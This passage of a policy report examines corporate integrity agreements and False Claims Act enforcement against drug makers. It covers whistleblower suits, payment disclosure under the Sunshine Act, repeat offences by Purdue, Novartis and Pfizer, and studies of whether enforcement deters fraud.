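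The whistleblowers wrote these allegations with their lawyers to win a case, and the sample leaves out suits the government declined to join. Still, the department had investigated each case first, and 16 of the 18 had settled, for a total of $7.9 billion. If the allegations are broadly right, an outside reviewer who read these companies' written policies would have found proper rules and might have missed the spoken instructions to ignore them.

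### Rewards for whistleblowers

A successful whistleblower normally receives 15–25% of what the government recovers if it joins the case, and 25–30% if it does not. Veloxis agreed to pay the federal government $21.2 million for false claims, so a 15–25% share would be $3.2 million to $5.3 million. State recoveries could add to that. But when the parties signed the settlement, they had not agreed on a share, and the Department of Justice kept the right to argue that the whistleblower should get nothing.

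A whistleblower can also continue a suit that the government declines to join. Citeline's *Biogen Agrees To One Of Largest FCA Settlements Without DOJ Intervention* describes a suit over payments to doctors who prescribed Biogen's multiple sclerosis drugs. Biogen agreed to pay $900 million even though the Justice Department chose not to join the case. Private suits can therefore make up for a lack of staff or interest at the department.

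Congress strengthened whistleblowers' incentives to sue in 1986, 2009 and 2010, and GAO links those changes to the growing number of cases they bring. In fiscal year 2017, whistleblowers started 491 of the 544 new health care matters that the Justice Department handled under the False Claims Act.

### Internal complaints

Agreements require an internal reporting channel. At Veloxis, this channel must let staff report anonymously or go straight to the compliance officer, and the company may not make them speak to a manager first or retaliate against them. The compliance officer investigates every complaint and reports the results to the chief executive and the board. The annual report summarises complaints about the health programmes, the drugs they pay for or the FDA's rules, so such a complaint can reach the government without the employee going to court.

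Employees have a financial reason to sue instead of reporting misconduct internally, because an internal report pays nothing and a lawsuit may pay millions. Delay is also risky. While an employee spends a year waiting for the compliance officer, a colleague may sue first, and the Justice Department joins only the first complaint it receives about a scheme, or a later one that adds new information.

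That competition harms the public. The Veloxis kickbacks, for example, went on for almost three years after the whistleblower sued. A compliance officer with enough authority could have stopped them within weeks, but the company has admitted that its chief executive and two vice presidents directed the payments to pharmacies. A complaint that reached the chief executive would probably have achieved little and might have put the employee at risk.

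The two channels also support each other. A company that knows its employees can sue has a strong reason to take internal complaints seriously, especially since a logged complaint that it ignored would help prove it acted knowingly. The internal channel works best for problems that senior managers would want to fix, such as a rogue sales team. Lawsuits matter most when those managers are part of the scheme, and in Kesselheim and colleagues' sample, the whistleblowers said every internal practice they described was company-wide.

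### From a settlement to a national law

Some reporting duties have spread from settlements to the whole industry. In 2007 the Justice Department settled with five companies that made nearly 95% of the hip and knee implants sold in the United States. The department was concerned that the companies had paid surgeons consulting fees for using their products. The settlement required them to disclose their payments to doctors.

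Drug makers accepted similar terms in other settlements. ProPublica, a news organisation, combined the disclosures of 17 companies into a database covering nearly $4 billion in payments from 2009 to 2013. In 2010 the Physician Payments Sunshine Act, the law behind the federal Open Payments register, extended the duty to drug and device makers nationwide. Companies began recording payments in August 2013, and the public could search the register from September 2014.

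*Assessment of Pharmaceutical Company and Device Manufacturer Payments to Gastroenterologists* (Nusrat, Syed and colleagues, 2018) attributes the law partly to the implant settlement. Earlier disclosure laws in several states, including Massachusetts and Minnesota, and a 2009 Institute of Medicine warning about conflicts of interest also influenced it. But the settlements had shown that companies could publish these figures and stay in business.

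The 2026 Veloxis agreement shows how far the duty to disclose payments has moved from these agreements into law. On payments, it requires the company only to describe the types it makes on its website, link to the federal payments register and explain how to search it.

### Whether disclosure changed payments

Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2024), in *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, compared payments before and after the national law. They studied meals and travel paid for by AstraZeneca, Eli Lilly, Novartis and Pfizer from 2012 to 2019. Massachusetts and Minnesota served as the comparison group because their own disclosure laws were already in force. The researchers compared each with the average of four neighbouring states that had no such law:

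effect = (change in the neighbouring states) − (change in Massachusetts or Minnesota)

Subtracting the second change removes any trend that affected both groups, such as a general cut in marketing budgets.

After the law, about 888 fewer doctors a year received meals in the average neighbouring state compared with Massachusetts, and 885 fewer compared with Minnesota. Spending on meals fell by about $47,000 a year relative to Minnesota and by $113,000 relative to Massachusetts, but the Massachusetts result was not statistically significant. Travel payments showed no significant change in the main analysis, although further tests suggested that fewer doctors received them in some states.

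The study's figures for 2012 and 2013 exist only because legal settlements had already forced these companies to disclose their payments. The researchers therefore measured what a national law added to earlier disclosure, and the effect on a company with no such history could be larger. The data source also changed when the law took effect. Each comparison rests on just 16 yearly observations, too few for the exact effect sizes to carry much weight.

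*Impact of US industry payment disclosure laws on payments to surgeons* (Rhee, Stanic and Ross, 2020) used the implant settlement as a natural experiment. Orthopaedic surgeons had been subject to disclosure since 2007, but most other surgeons were new to it when the national register began. If publicity discourages payments, payments to the other surgeons should then have fallen relative to payments to orthopaedic surgeons.

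From 2014 to 2017, the number of payments per surgeon rose 9% among the other surgeons relative to orthopaedic surgeons, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The relative value of payments fell 8.9%, as the researchers had expected. Payments other than food and drink fell most, by 21.3%, and research payments did not change significantly.

The fall in value is less impressive than it sounds, because the median yearly total rose for both groups, from $171 to $188 for the other surgeons and from $247 to $301 for orthopaedic surgeons. The data also begin after companies had started reporting, so they don't include any immediate reaction to the law. Rhee and colleagues think disclosure may be reducing undue influence, but something else, such as new orthopaedic products, could have widened the gap.

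Together, the two studies suggest that disclosure had a modest effect, and the better evidence is for meals. In Nusrat and colleagues' 2016 data on gastroenterologists, food made up 90% of the payments but only 12% of the spending, while consulting and speaking fees made up 4% of the payments and 63% of the spending. Cheng and colleagues left such fees out because companies had not defined them consistently before the law.

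A public register is also only as accurate as the records behind it. Veloxis employees listed people who had not attended as guests at meals, which lowered the apparent cost per doctor. A $1,200 dinner for six doctors comes to $200 each, but listing six absent guests lowers the figure to $100. The employees also left some doctors off the lists and recorded spending on doctors under other categories. Veloxis sent the false figures to the government for four years.

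Veloxis's $1.55 million penalty was the largest ever under the Sunshine Act, according to HHS-OIG's *Veloxis Pharmaceuticals Agrees to Pay Over $46M* (2026). Mintz (2026) notes that the government has rarely brought claims under the Act. A whistleblower started the case that exposed the false figures.

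## Drug companies that broke the law again

Several large drug makers have signed an integrity agreement and then paid to settle another fraud case a few years later. Whether the later case counts against the agreement depends on when the company broke the law:

- Before it signed. The investigation simply took years to finish, and the agreement could not have prevented the offence.
- While the agreement was in force. The company broke the law despite the reviews, certifications and reporting duties.
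- After the agreement ended. The oversight may have worked for five years, but its effect did not last.

The date of a settlement is weak evidence of which of these happened. Veloxis stopped paying kickbacks in 2023 and settled in 2026. If it had signed an agreement over some other matter in 2024, the 2026 settlement would have looked like a repeat offence, even though the kickbacks stopped before the agreement. A company may also finish its five-year agreement with a clean record because nobody has yet discovered what it did.

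Many schemes begin before an agreement and continue after it takes effect. Only the later conduct is evidence of whether the agreement worked, because by then the company had promised to obey the law and to report probable violations.

### Purdue's crimes under its agreement

In 2007 an affiliate of Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin. Prosecutors agreed not to charge Purdue Pharma itself, on conditions set out in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Attachment C to Plea Agreement*, including that the company sign a corporate integrity agreement. The integrity agreement ran for five years, and the inspector general closed it in January 2013.

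When Massachusetts later sued over its opioid marketing, Purdue Pharma (2019) complained in its defence that the state had left out the inspector general's finding that Purdue had fulfilled its corporate integrity agreement. It added that an outside reviewer had evaluated "specified elements" of its compliance programme. In November 2020 Purdue pleaded guilty to three federal felonies, two of which had begun by the agreement's second year.

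The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement with Purdue Pharma L.P* (2020) gives the dates of the conduct that the company admitted. Set against the agreement, they look like this:

| Conduct | Dates | Timing | Reviewer's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling doctors that OxyContin was less addictive than other painkillers | Settled in 2007 | Before | Covered in detail |
| Deceiving the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and marketing to suspect prescribers | May 2007 to March 2017 | During and after | Not covered |
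| Paying two doctors to prescribe | June 2009 to March 2017 | During and after | No test of individual payments |
| Paying a medical-records company to promote opioids | 2016 | After | No review in force |

The May 2007 start date probably marks the end of the period the first settlement covered, since Purdue's problems with suspect prescribers began before then. Prosecutors say the company had good reason to suspect one of them by November 2003.

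#### The suspect prescribers

Since 2002, Purdue had run a programme to detect diversion, the movement of legal drugs into illegal use. Sales representatives had to report warning signs, such as long lines of patients, many patients paying cash, or unlicensed staff writing prescriptions. Senior employees then decided whether representatives should keep visiting the doctor. Doctors the company stopped visiting went on a list called "Region Zero".

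The DEA licenses the makers of controlled drugs and limits how much they can produce each year. Purdue admitted that it had failed to give the agency complete information about more than 100 prescribers whom its programme had flagged, and that it had kept visiting prescribers even though it knew enough to stop. It also supported its requests for production quotas with sales figures that included over 1.4 million OxyContin prescriptions from Region Zero prescribers, without telling the DEA that these were included.

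The U.S. Department of Justice's charging document, *United States of America v. Purdue Pharma L.P.*, lists 22 misleading submissions to the DEA. Sixteen of them date from February 2008 to April 2010, within the first three years of Purdue's corporate integrity agreement.

The charging document also gives the history of individual doctors, in more detail than the facts Purdue formally admitted. One was a heavy prescriber in Nevada:

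1. In October 2009 a sales representative passed on a pharmacist's complaint that the doctor's patients were selling their pills. The visits continued.
2. In June 2010 a second report said that a pharmacy manager knew the doctor as the "Candyman", for putting every patient on the highest possible dose. A third report followed in July.
3. In August 2010 Purdue put the doctor in Region Zero. The doctor's patients still redeemed at least 80 of the company's discount cards while the doctor was on the list.
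4. In August 2011 another representative asked to resume visits, mentioning that competitors were calling on the doctor. In October Purdue agreed, although it knew that the doctor had let an unsupervised nurse write prescriptions.

Purdue never referred the doctor to the DEA. From the first warning until it disbanded its opioid sales force in 2018, it made about 371 sales visits and earned more than $4.9 million from the doctor's OxyContin prescriptions.

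In April 2011, while this doctor was still in Region Zero, a senior Purdue lawyer and a senior member of the compliance team met DEA officials and described the diversion programme. According to prosecutors, Purdue assured the agency that year that the programme was effective. The integrity agreement relied on the compliance department to find and report misconduct, but one of the department's senior members was helping to give another agency a misleading picture.

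#### What the reviewer examined

HHS-OIG's 2007 agreement with Purdue gave the independent review organization tasks closely tied to the offence the company had just settled. Purdue's representatives had misled doctors about addiction, so the organization examined what representatives told doctors.

In the second and fourth years, the reviewer studied nine sets of policies and systems, including those for marketing materials, for answering doctors' questions and for paying sales staff. Every year it also tested two samples:

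- It drew 75 questions that doctors had put to Purdue after contact with a representative. Sixty concerned sensitive subjects such as addiction, withdrawal or unapproved uses, and the compliance officer had already marked 40 of those as possible signs of improper promotion. The reviewer checked how the company had recorded and followed up the questions.
- It drew 50 forms on which managers had recorded their observations of representatives at work. Managers had to accompany each representative for at least five full days a year. For 40 of the 50 representatives in the sample, the compliance department had already followed up a possible problem.

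These were sensible tests for false sales claims. If a representative told doctors that OxyContin was hard to abuse, a doctor might send the company an odd question about it, or the representative might repeat the claim in front of a manager. But with the doctor in Nevada, the problem was that Purdue was promoting opioids to that doctor at all. A representative could make the visit, use only approved materials, answer every question correctly and still pass.

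Neither the nine topics nor the two samples included the diversion programme, although it was almost five years old when the agreement began. The agreement was also meant to promote compliance with the rules of the health programmes and the FDA. The duty to guard against diversion comes from drug-control law, which the DEA enforces. The inspector general had carefully covered the laws it knew best, but Purdue's most serious new offences were against the DEA.

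#### Whether a wider review would have caught it

A reviewer with access to the diversion files would probably have found the problem, even with a small sample. Prosecutors say that between 2007 and 2018 Purdue received reports or reviewed data on about 6,500 prescribers and pharmacies. In over 100 cases it kept marketing to a prescriber despite signs of diversion. Suppose the reviewer had drawn 50 of these files at random, and 100 of the 6,500 were of this kind. The chance of finding at least one is:

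1 − (1 − 100/6,500)^50 ≈ 54%

If the share stayed the same, five annual samples would have raised the chance to about 98%.

The reviewer would have seen another pattern much sooner. According to prosecutors, in thousands of cases Purdue stopped visiting a prescriber but didn't tell the authorities, and kept earning money from the prescriptions. Even if there were only 2,000 such cases, a sample of 50 files would contain about 15. Purdue's rules called for telling the authorities where "appropriate", so the company could have defended any one decision not to report, but 15 in a sample of 50 would have been harder to explain.

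New York's attorney general, an outside investigator, later found part of the problem. In a settlement with that office, Purdue admitted that its representatives had contacted doctors on its no-call list, according to Pain News Network's *Purdue Pharma's 'Misleading' Websites*. Unlike the reviewer, the state had subpoena power and could choose its own questions.

#### The payments to doctors

The agreement came closer to catching the kickbacks. It required Purdue to have policies to keep its payments to doctors lawful, including those for speaker programmes and consulting. Purdue also had to report any probable kickback. The reviewer may have looked at how Purdue approved money for promotional events in general, but its annual samples did not include any speaker's contract, invoice or performance.

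Such a test might well have exposed one of the two doctors. Prosecutors say Purdue paid this doctor to give about 85 talks, although its staff thought the doctor spoke as if "he had marbles in his mouth". In 2011 audience members reported that they could not follow the talks. When an internal audit flagged the doctor's unusually high doses in December 2010, senior executives stopped the inquiry, and one mentioned having had dinner with the doctor the night before. From about 2010 to 2018, the doctor wrote more OxyContin prescriptions paid for by Medicare than anyone else in the country.

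A random sample of speakers could easily have missed this doctor. A list of speakers ranked by what they prescribed would have put the doctor at or near the top, and the file should have contained the audience's complaints. The other doctor told a representative in December 2010 that Purdue's products would be up for re-evaluation unless the company hired the doctor as a speaker. Purdue did so in March 2011, paying $1,500 to $2,000 a talk. The evidence in that case was mostly in internal messages, which a reviewer checking contracts might never have read.

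The 2026 Veloxis agreement, with its yearly audits of individual consulting arrangements, is a clear improvement on this.

#### After the oversight ended

In May 2013, four months after the inspector general closed the agreement, Purdue hired a consulting firm to find ways to raise OxyContin sales. The resulting plan, "Evolve to Excellence", called for at least 24 sales visits a year to the doctors who prescribed the most. This account comes from the Justice Department's civil allegations, which Purdue denied except for what it admitted in its guilty plea.

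Purdue may have waited for the reviewers to leave, as the timing suggests, or it may have been responding to falling sales. OxyContin sales had been declining since August 2010, when Purdue replaced the original tablet with one that was harder to crush and inject. According to the same allegations, Purdue had also been directing its representatives to the heaviest prescribers since 2010, so the new plan intensified a strategy that the company had already followed under the agreement.

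The 2016 payments clearly fall outside the agreement. Purdue paid Practice Fusion, which supplied doctors with electronic health records, $959,700 for a project that included on-screen alerts about patients' pain. Purdue admitted that one purpose was to increase sales of its opioids. Even a perfect reviewer of speaker fees in 2010 could not have foreseen these payments, and by 2016 nobody was required to check for them.

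#### The penalties came too late

The inspector general could inspect Purdue and demand stipulated penalties for no more than 120 days after receiving the company's final report and any follow-up material. Purdue pleaded guilty almost eight years after the agreement closed, too late for the inspector general to punish any breach under the agreement. A clause allowing penalties for breaches discovered later would fix this and place little burden on an honest company.

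The criminal sentence took even longer. On April 28, 2026, a federal court in New Jersey fined Purdue $3.544 billion and ordered it to forfeit $2 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*. The Justice Department will collect $225 million, about 4% of the total, if the company's remaining assets go to its creditors, according to KTVU's *$5.5B judgment against Purdue Pharma paves way for opioid deal* (2026). Most of the creditors are state and local governments dealing with the opioid crisis, so a larger payment to the department would have come partly at their expense.

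Purdue's conviction also meant exclusion from the health programmes, nominally the harshest penalty. But the company was due to stop operating on May 1, three days after the sentence, and its plea agreement allowed it to withdraw its guilty plea if the inspector general moved to exclude the public-benefit company that would replace it. Exclusion therefore threatened a company that was about to close, and the drugs stayed on the market.

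Judge Madeline Cox Arleo said that the authorities had repeatedly failed to rein in Purdue Pharma. "Your government failed you," she said at the hearing (Fox Business, *Purdue Pharma sentenced to $5.5B in opioid criminal case*, 2026).

### Novartis and its three rounds

The US business of the Swiss drug maker Novartis signed an integrity agreement in 2010, extended it in 2015 and signed a new one in 2020. The 2020 agreement accompanied two settlements made on the same day.

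The larger settlement, of $591 million in federal false-claims payments, concerned speaker events. Novartis had paid doctors to give talks, often over expensive dinners, and the government treated the fees and meals as kickbacks for prescribing its drugs. The payments ran from 2002 to 2011, ending a little more than a year after Novartis signed its first agreement. Most of them came too early to show whether the agreement worked, but the fact that they continued after the company had accepted oversight does count against it.

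The other settlement was much smaller, at about $51 million, but it is stronger evidence. A drug maker may not pay a Medicare patient's share of the cost of its own drug, because the payment could induce the patient to use it. It may, however, donate to an independent charity that helps patients with their bills. The government alleged that Novartis used such charities to steer money to patients taking its drugs. The alleged payments ran from 2010 to 2014, almost entirely within the first agreement's term.

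The 2015 extension followed a third case. In 2013, with the first agreement still in force, the government sued Novartis for giving specialty pharmacies rebates and patient referrals in return for promoting two of its drugs. Some of that conduct took place during the agreement's term. Novartis paid $390 million, and the inspector general extended its oversight by five years instead of excluding the company. Copeland criticised this pattern of fining a company again and then prolonging the same agreement.

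The inspector general changed its approach in 2020. Under the new agreement, Novartis had to stop paying outside doctors to speak at in-person events. It could still pay for some online talks, mainly in the period after the FDA approved a new drug or a new use. That November, the inspector general warned the whole industry about paid speaker events, saying it doubted how much educational value they had.

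The new agreement's five-year term ended in 2025. Even a clean record so far would be weak evidence that the ban worked, because almost nine years passed between the last speaker payments and the settlement over them. Cases about offences from the early 2020s could still be under seal.

### Rules on procedure and rules on conduct

Most duties in an integrity agreement are procedural. The company may continue a risky activity, such as paying doctors to speak, if it documents the need and pays a fair fee. A conduct rule, like the one Novartis accepted in 2020, bans or limits the activity itself.

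Purdue's pay for sales staff shows how little a procedural rule can achieve. Its 2007 agreement required policies to ensure that bonuses did not "inappropriately motivate" improper promotion, and the reviewer had to report how far pay depended on sales. But the clause did not bar sales bonuses. The Justice Department later alleged that from 2010 to 2013 Purdue tied representatives' bonuses to the number of OxyContin prescriptions written by the doctors they visited. A reviewer could have described this system accurately and still found that the company had a policy. GSK's ban on bonuses based on territory sales addressed the same problem with a rule on conduct.

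Conduct rules, such as a ban on in-person events, are much easier to check than a ban on bribery. To decide whether a speaker's fee was a bribe, a reviewer has to judge the quality of the talk, the need for it and the company's motive. If in-person events are banned, a single paid dinner is a breach whatever the motive. An employee can recognise it without legal training, and a waiter or a rival's sales representative could report it.

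The inspector general went furthest with Insys Therapeutics, whose executives had faced charges over kickbacks for Subsys, a fentanyl spray. Its agreement required the company to sell the drug, which Citeline's *Insys Must Divest Subsys, Buprenorphine Candidate Products* called an apparently unprecedented step. Another company could keep supplying patients while Insys lost the business it had abused. This is close to the middle penalty Copeland proposed. But Insys filed for bankruptcy within days of the settlement, so the case does not show how a financially healthy company would have behaved afterwards. Purdue's court-ordered ban on promoting opioids has lasted longer, although Purdue had already stopped promoting them when the ban began.

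There are good reasons to use such rules sparingly. Some speaker events teach doctors about a new drug, and a ban stops those too. A company that expects to lose sales to rivals may resist signing, or may resume the practice later, as GSK did with individual sales targets.

A company can also respond to a narrow ban by spending the same money another way. Purdue paid doctors to speak and paid a software company to show doctors prompts on their screens, and a ban on speaker fees would not have covered the software deal. Procedural rules can cover methods that nobody has thought of yet. For instance, a requirement to document the purpose of every payment intended to influence prescribing would have applied to the software deal, if enforced.

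A ban makes sense for an activity that a company has repeatedly abused and patients can do without. Procedures are needed for activities that must continue, such as paying researchers, and for offences that nobody has foreseen. In Novartis's case, the inspector general imposed the ban only after ten years of procedural oversight.

### Pfizer's successive agreements

Pfizer signed integrity agreements in 2002, 2004, 2009 and 2018. The first two came largely from its purchase of another drug maker, Warner-Lambert, in 2000. The 2002 case concerned Medicaid rebates on the cholesterol drug Lipitor, and the 2004 case the promotion of the epilepsy drug Neurontin for unapproved uses. Warner-Lambert started the Neurontin scheme in the 1990s, before Pfizer bought the company or signed any agreement, so the 2004 settlement does not show that the 2002 agreement failed.

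In 2009, Pfizer paid $2.3 billion, and a subsidiary pleaded guilty to promoting the painkiller Bextra, which was on sale from 2002 to 2005, for uses and doses that the FDA had not approved. The civil part of the settlement also covered other drugs, including the nerve-pain drug Lyrica, and some of that conduct continued until 2008. Much of the conduct in the case therefore took place while the 2004 agreement was in force. One of the prosecutors said that Pfizer had been breaking the same laws while its lawyers were in the prosecutors' office negotiating the Neurontin settlement.

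Pfizer also repeated the same type of offence. The 2004 agreement was a response to marketing for unapproved uses, so its training, policies and reviews should have been aimed at what Pfizer went on doing. Purdue's reviewer was examining the wrong activities, so its failure is easier to excuse.

In 2018 Pfizer paid about $24 million in a case much like Novartis's, over donations to a charity that covered Medicare patients' costs. The alleged conduct took place both before and after the 2009 agreement ended in 2014, so this settlement is mixed evidence. It was about a hundredth the size of the 2009 settlement, which could mean that Pfizer's conduct had improved, but the size of a settlement also depends on the drug's sales and the legal theory.

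### How common repeat agreements are

GAO found 15 entities that signed more than one agreement between July 2005 and July 2017. Pfizer, Merck and Sanofi had two each. CVS Caremark, a pharmacy and drug-benefits company, had the most, with four. Most of the others were ambulance companies, hospitals and other care providers.

The 15 entities that signed more than once account for 34 of the 652 agreements. The other 618 agreements were each with a different entity, so about 2.4% of the 633 entities signed again. The rate is higher for drug makers if the six agreements with Pfizer, Merck and Sanofi are among the 37 that GAO classed as drug makers'. In that case, three of 34 drug makers signed again, or about 9%, compared with 2% of everyone else. With only three companies, the difference could easily be due to chance.

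The inspector general's office has told critics that repeat offences are rare and tend to involve different business units. The first claim is fair for health care as a whole. The second is true of some cases, such as Pfizer's with Warner-Lambert, but it is a weak defence because an agreement normally binds the whole company, not just the unit that offended. Purdue's agreement covered its owners, directors and employees, and the company's later crimes involved the same drug and sales force.

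The count of repeat agreements also misses some of the worst cases:

- Purdue appears in GAO's figures with one agreement, because prosecutors did not charge the later crimes until 2020.
- Novartis appears only on a separate list of five entities whose agreements the inspector general extended. Its extension, of five years, was the longest. Counting Novartis as a repeat would raise the drug makers' rate to about 12%.
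- Pfizer's agreements of 2002 and 2004 predate the database, and its agreement of 2018 came after GAO had finished counting.
- A company that signed in 2016 had almost no time to offend again, let alone for the government to find out.

Broader counts of penalties make the industry look much worse. In a 2020 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Arnold, Stewart and Beck found that 22 of 26 large drug companies had paid penalties for illegal activity from 2003 to 2016. Eleven companies paid 88% of the total, which was about $33 billion. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, counted 412 settlements between drug makers and federal or state governments from 1991 to 2017, worth $38.6 billion.

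These totals cover many kinds of offence and are grouped by when the company paid, so they mix conduct from before, during and after any integrity agreement. They show that large drug companies often break the law, or at least often pay to settle claims that they did, but not whether integrity agreements made this more or less common.

To judge whether the agreements reduce lawbreaking, one would need to know what the same companies would have done without them. Companies sign because the inspector general considers them risky, so one would expect them to offend more often than others even if the agreements helped. They are also watched more closely, and a violation they report themselves might have stayed hidden at another company. A company with dozens of drugs and thousands of sales staff also has more chances to break the law, and it inherits the old offences of every business it buys.

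Suppose 30% of companies with agreements offend again within ten years. If 50% of similar companies without agreements reoffend, the agreements prevent two in every five repeat offences. If only 20% do, the agreements may be increasing reoffending, or the inspector general may have picked the companies most likely to reoffend. Telling these possibilities apart requires a study with a suitable comparison group, because the repeat rate among companies with agreements is 30% in every case.

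Individual cases can still show that monitoring under an integrity agreement does not guarantee that a company will obey the law. Purdue deceived a federal agency throughout the five years of its agreement, and the inspector general then certified that it had done everything the agreement required.

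## Measured effects of enforcement and oversight on conduct

No published study appears to have fairly tested whether corporate integrity agreements change drug makers' conduct. A fair test would follow companies that signed an agreement and similar companies that did not, and would measure their conduct in a way that did not depend on anyone catching them. The nearest research covers hospitals, ambulance companies, nursing homes and the prescribing of particular drugs, and most of it measures the effect of an investigation or lawsuit rather than an agreement.

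### What a fair test would need

Companies that sign an agreement are riskier than others from the start, which makes the agreement's effect hard to isolate. A researcher might address this by comparing companies just above and just below the inspector general's usual threshold for larger companies, a loss to the health programmes of at least $1 million. The two groups should be much alike, except that more of those above the threshold will have signed. This could work for hospitals and clinics, but drug makers' settlements averaged about $320 million, far above the threshold.

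Measuring conduct is just as hard, because closer oversight can make a company look worse even when its conduct improves. Suppose a company commits ten violations a year and the government learns of 20% of them. After the company signs an agreement, it commits six a year and the government learns of 50%. The government now counts three violations a year instead of two, although the actual number has fallen by 40%.

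Insurance claims largely avoid this problem, because Medicare collects them whether or not anyone suspects fraud. They work well for cases about unnecessary treatment and less well for drug marketing. Claims can show how many patients received a drug for an unapproved use, but doctors may lawfully prescribe it that way without encouragement from the company. Claims also do not show kickbacks. The federal register of payments to doctors might show them, but it relies on companies' own reports, and Veloxis falsified its reports.

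There are also very few drug makers to study. Suppose half would offend again without an agreement and 30% with one, a large benefit. With 34 companies in each group, roughly the number of drug makers that signed agreements between 2005 and 2017, a standard statistical test would detect the difference only about 40% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take more than 90 companies in each group.

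A further difficulty is that a fraud case can change a company's conduct in three ways:

- The investigation may frighten it into stopping, sometimes years before the case ends.
- The fine, and the publicity that comes with it, may deter it from offending again.
- The duties in the integrity agreement may keep it in line for the next five years.

Companies usually agree to a fine and an integrity agreement in the same settlement. In August 2014, Community Health Systems, then the country's largest operator of acute care hospitals, settled a case over unnecessary admissions by agreeing to pay $98.15 million and enter a five-year integrity agreement (Hall Render, 2014). If its admissions fell afterwards, a before-and-after comparison could not show whether the fine or the agreement was responsible. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need companies that paid similar fines without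 signing an agreement.

### An investigation of heart implants

*Deterrence Effects of Antifraud and Abuse Enforcement in Health Care* (Howard and McCarthy, 2020) provides the best measurement of an investigation's effect. The paper examines the use of implantable defibrillators, devices that shock the heart back into a normal rhythm. Trials had found that the implants did not help patients who had recently had a heart attack or a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, such as an angioplasty. In 2005 Medicare said it would not pay for an implant within 40 days of a heart attack or 90 days of such a procedure, with some exceptions. Medicare nevertheless kept paying when hospitals billed for implants that broke this rule.

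A nurse who worked as a billing consultant noticed the pattern and filed a whistleblower suit with a colleague in 2008. In March 2010 the Justice Department began asking hospitals for patients' records. Between 2013 and 2016 it settled with nearly 500 hospitals for $280 million.

The investigation gave every hospital in the country reason to worry, so Howard and McCarthy had no unaffected hospitals to use as a comparison. They instead used implants in patients who already had a dangerous heart rhythm. Medicare covered these implants, and the investigators left them alone. The study's data cover all such procedures in Florida's community hospitals from 2006 to 2016.

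| Type of implant | Per year, January 2006 to March 2010 | Per year, April 2010 to December 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 90 days after an angioplasty | 678 | 283 | −58% |
| 91 to 180 days after an angioplasty | 178 | 240 | +35% |
| Up to 40 days after a heart attack | 905 | 458 | −49% |
| 41 to 180 days after a heart attack | 310 | 409 | +32% |
| Comparison implants | 2,145 | 1,640 | −24% |

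Implants inside the forbidden periods fell by about half, but implants just outside them rose, apparently because some doctors waited until Medicare would pay. Counting only the forbidden implants would therefore have exaggerated the effect on total use, so Howard and McCarthy counted all implants within 180 days. They estimate that by 2016 the investigation had reduced these implants by 22% (95% confidence interval 14% to 29%).

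The 22% estimate depends on how one projects what would have happened otherwise. If these implants had fallen in proportion to the comparison implants, there would have been about 1,583 a year after March 2010. There were about 1,391, or 12% fewer. This cruder figure does not contradict the 22%, because it averages almost seven years, including the first months, when hospitals were still adjusting. But it suggests that the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

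Medical research may also have contributed to the fall in implants. In March 2009 a new trial confirmed that early implants did not help patients after a heart attack, and the use of implants in those patients began to fall before the investigators wrote to hospitals. The comparison with other implants would not account for the trial's effect. However, the estimated fall was larger, at 27%, among angioplasty patients, whom the trial did not concern.

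The study also comes closer than most to separating the effect of the investigation from the effects of what followed, and most of the decline in implants seems to have come from the investigation itself. Implants fell by 20% in hospitals whose owners never settled, and so paid no fine in the case, and by 28% in hospitals whose owners settled. The fines and any new duties, such as one health system's agreement to use a checklist before each implant, might explain the 8-point difference. But the confidence intervals overlap, and the two groups already differed because the department had concentrated on hospitals that did many implants.

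Howard and McCarthy estimated the savings at $2.7 billion over ten years, nearly ten times the settlements. They scaled Florida's 392 avoided implants a year to the whole country and assumed that each would have cost $50,000 over the patient's lifetime. Medicare's share of the savings was $1.4 billion, about five times the settlements. The rest went to other payers, because hospitals also cut back on implants for patients without Medicare, whom the investigation did not cover.

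These results apply only partly to drug makers. The hospitals had broken a rule defined by a number of days, and they could find the violations in their own records. A drug maker under investigation for kickbacks faces a less definite rule and can hide the evidence better. The product at issue may also bring in a large share of its income, whereas a hospital can easily give up a few implants.

### Neurontin before and after the settlement

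The most direct evidence on a drug maker is less encouraging. *False Claims Act Prosecution Did Not Deter Off-Label Drug Use* (Kesselheim, Darby and colleagues, 2011) examined Neurontin, an epilepsy drug that Warner-Lambert promoted for unapproved uses. The study used insurance records to count older people with low incomes in Pennsylvania and New Jersey who started the drug between 1994 and 2005. It used each patient's diagnoses and other prescriptions to infer what the drug was for.

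They then looked for a change in the trend at three dates:

1. In August 1996 a whistleblower sued under seal. The company soon knew, because it received subpoenas and questions, but the public did not. New use for psychiatric disorders and nerve pain grew faster than before.
2. In January 2000 a judge unsealed the suit. Unapproved use kept growing at about the same rate, by roughly nine new patients per 10,000 people enrolled each quarter. Growth in the approved use, for epilepsy, slowed.
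3. In May 2004 the company pleaded guilty and paid $430 million. New use then fell for every condition.

Unapproved use did not slow when the company learned of the investigation or when the public did, though the researchers had expected it to slow both times. They found weak evidence that the settlement deterred anyone and no evidence that the earlier stages did.

Even the fall after the settlement may not have been a response to the company's wrongdoing. The quarterly trend turned down by about 15 patients per 10,000 for psychiatric uses and by about three for epilepsy. But roughly five times as many patients had been starting the drug for psychiatric disorders or nerve pain as for epilepsy, so doctors may have cut back on all uses in similar proportions. That would harm people with epilepsy who needed the drug. Two rival treatments for nerve pain, which the FDA approved in late 2004,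 could also explain some of the fall.

The study measures doctors' prescriptions rather than the company's conduct, and its results fit more than one account of that conduct. Warner-Lambert, and later its new owner Pfizer, may have kept promoting the drug illegally. Kesselheim and colleagues point out that this would have been hard to call irrational, because unapproved uses brought in about $2 billion in 2004 alone. Alternatively, the promotion may have stopped while its effects lasted, since doctors had formed habits and could still read the articles the company had paid for. A company that had stopped promoting a drug illegally could therefore appear, on this measure, to be still doing so for years.

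The 19 months after the settlement are the relevant period for integrity agreements. Pfizer signed its 2004 agreement as part of the same resolution, so any change in that period combines the effects of the fine, the news coverage, the new duties and the new competitors. The study cannot separate these effects because it covers one drug and has no comparison group.

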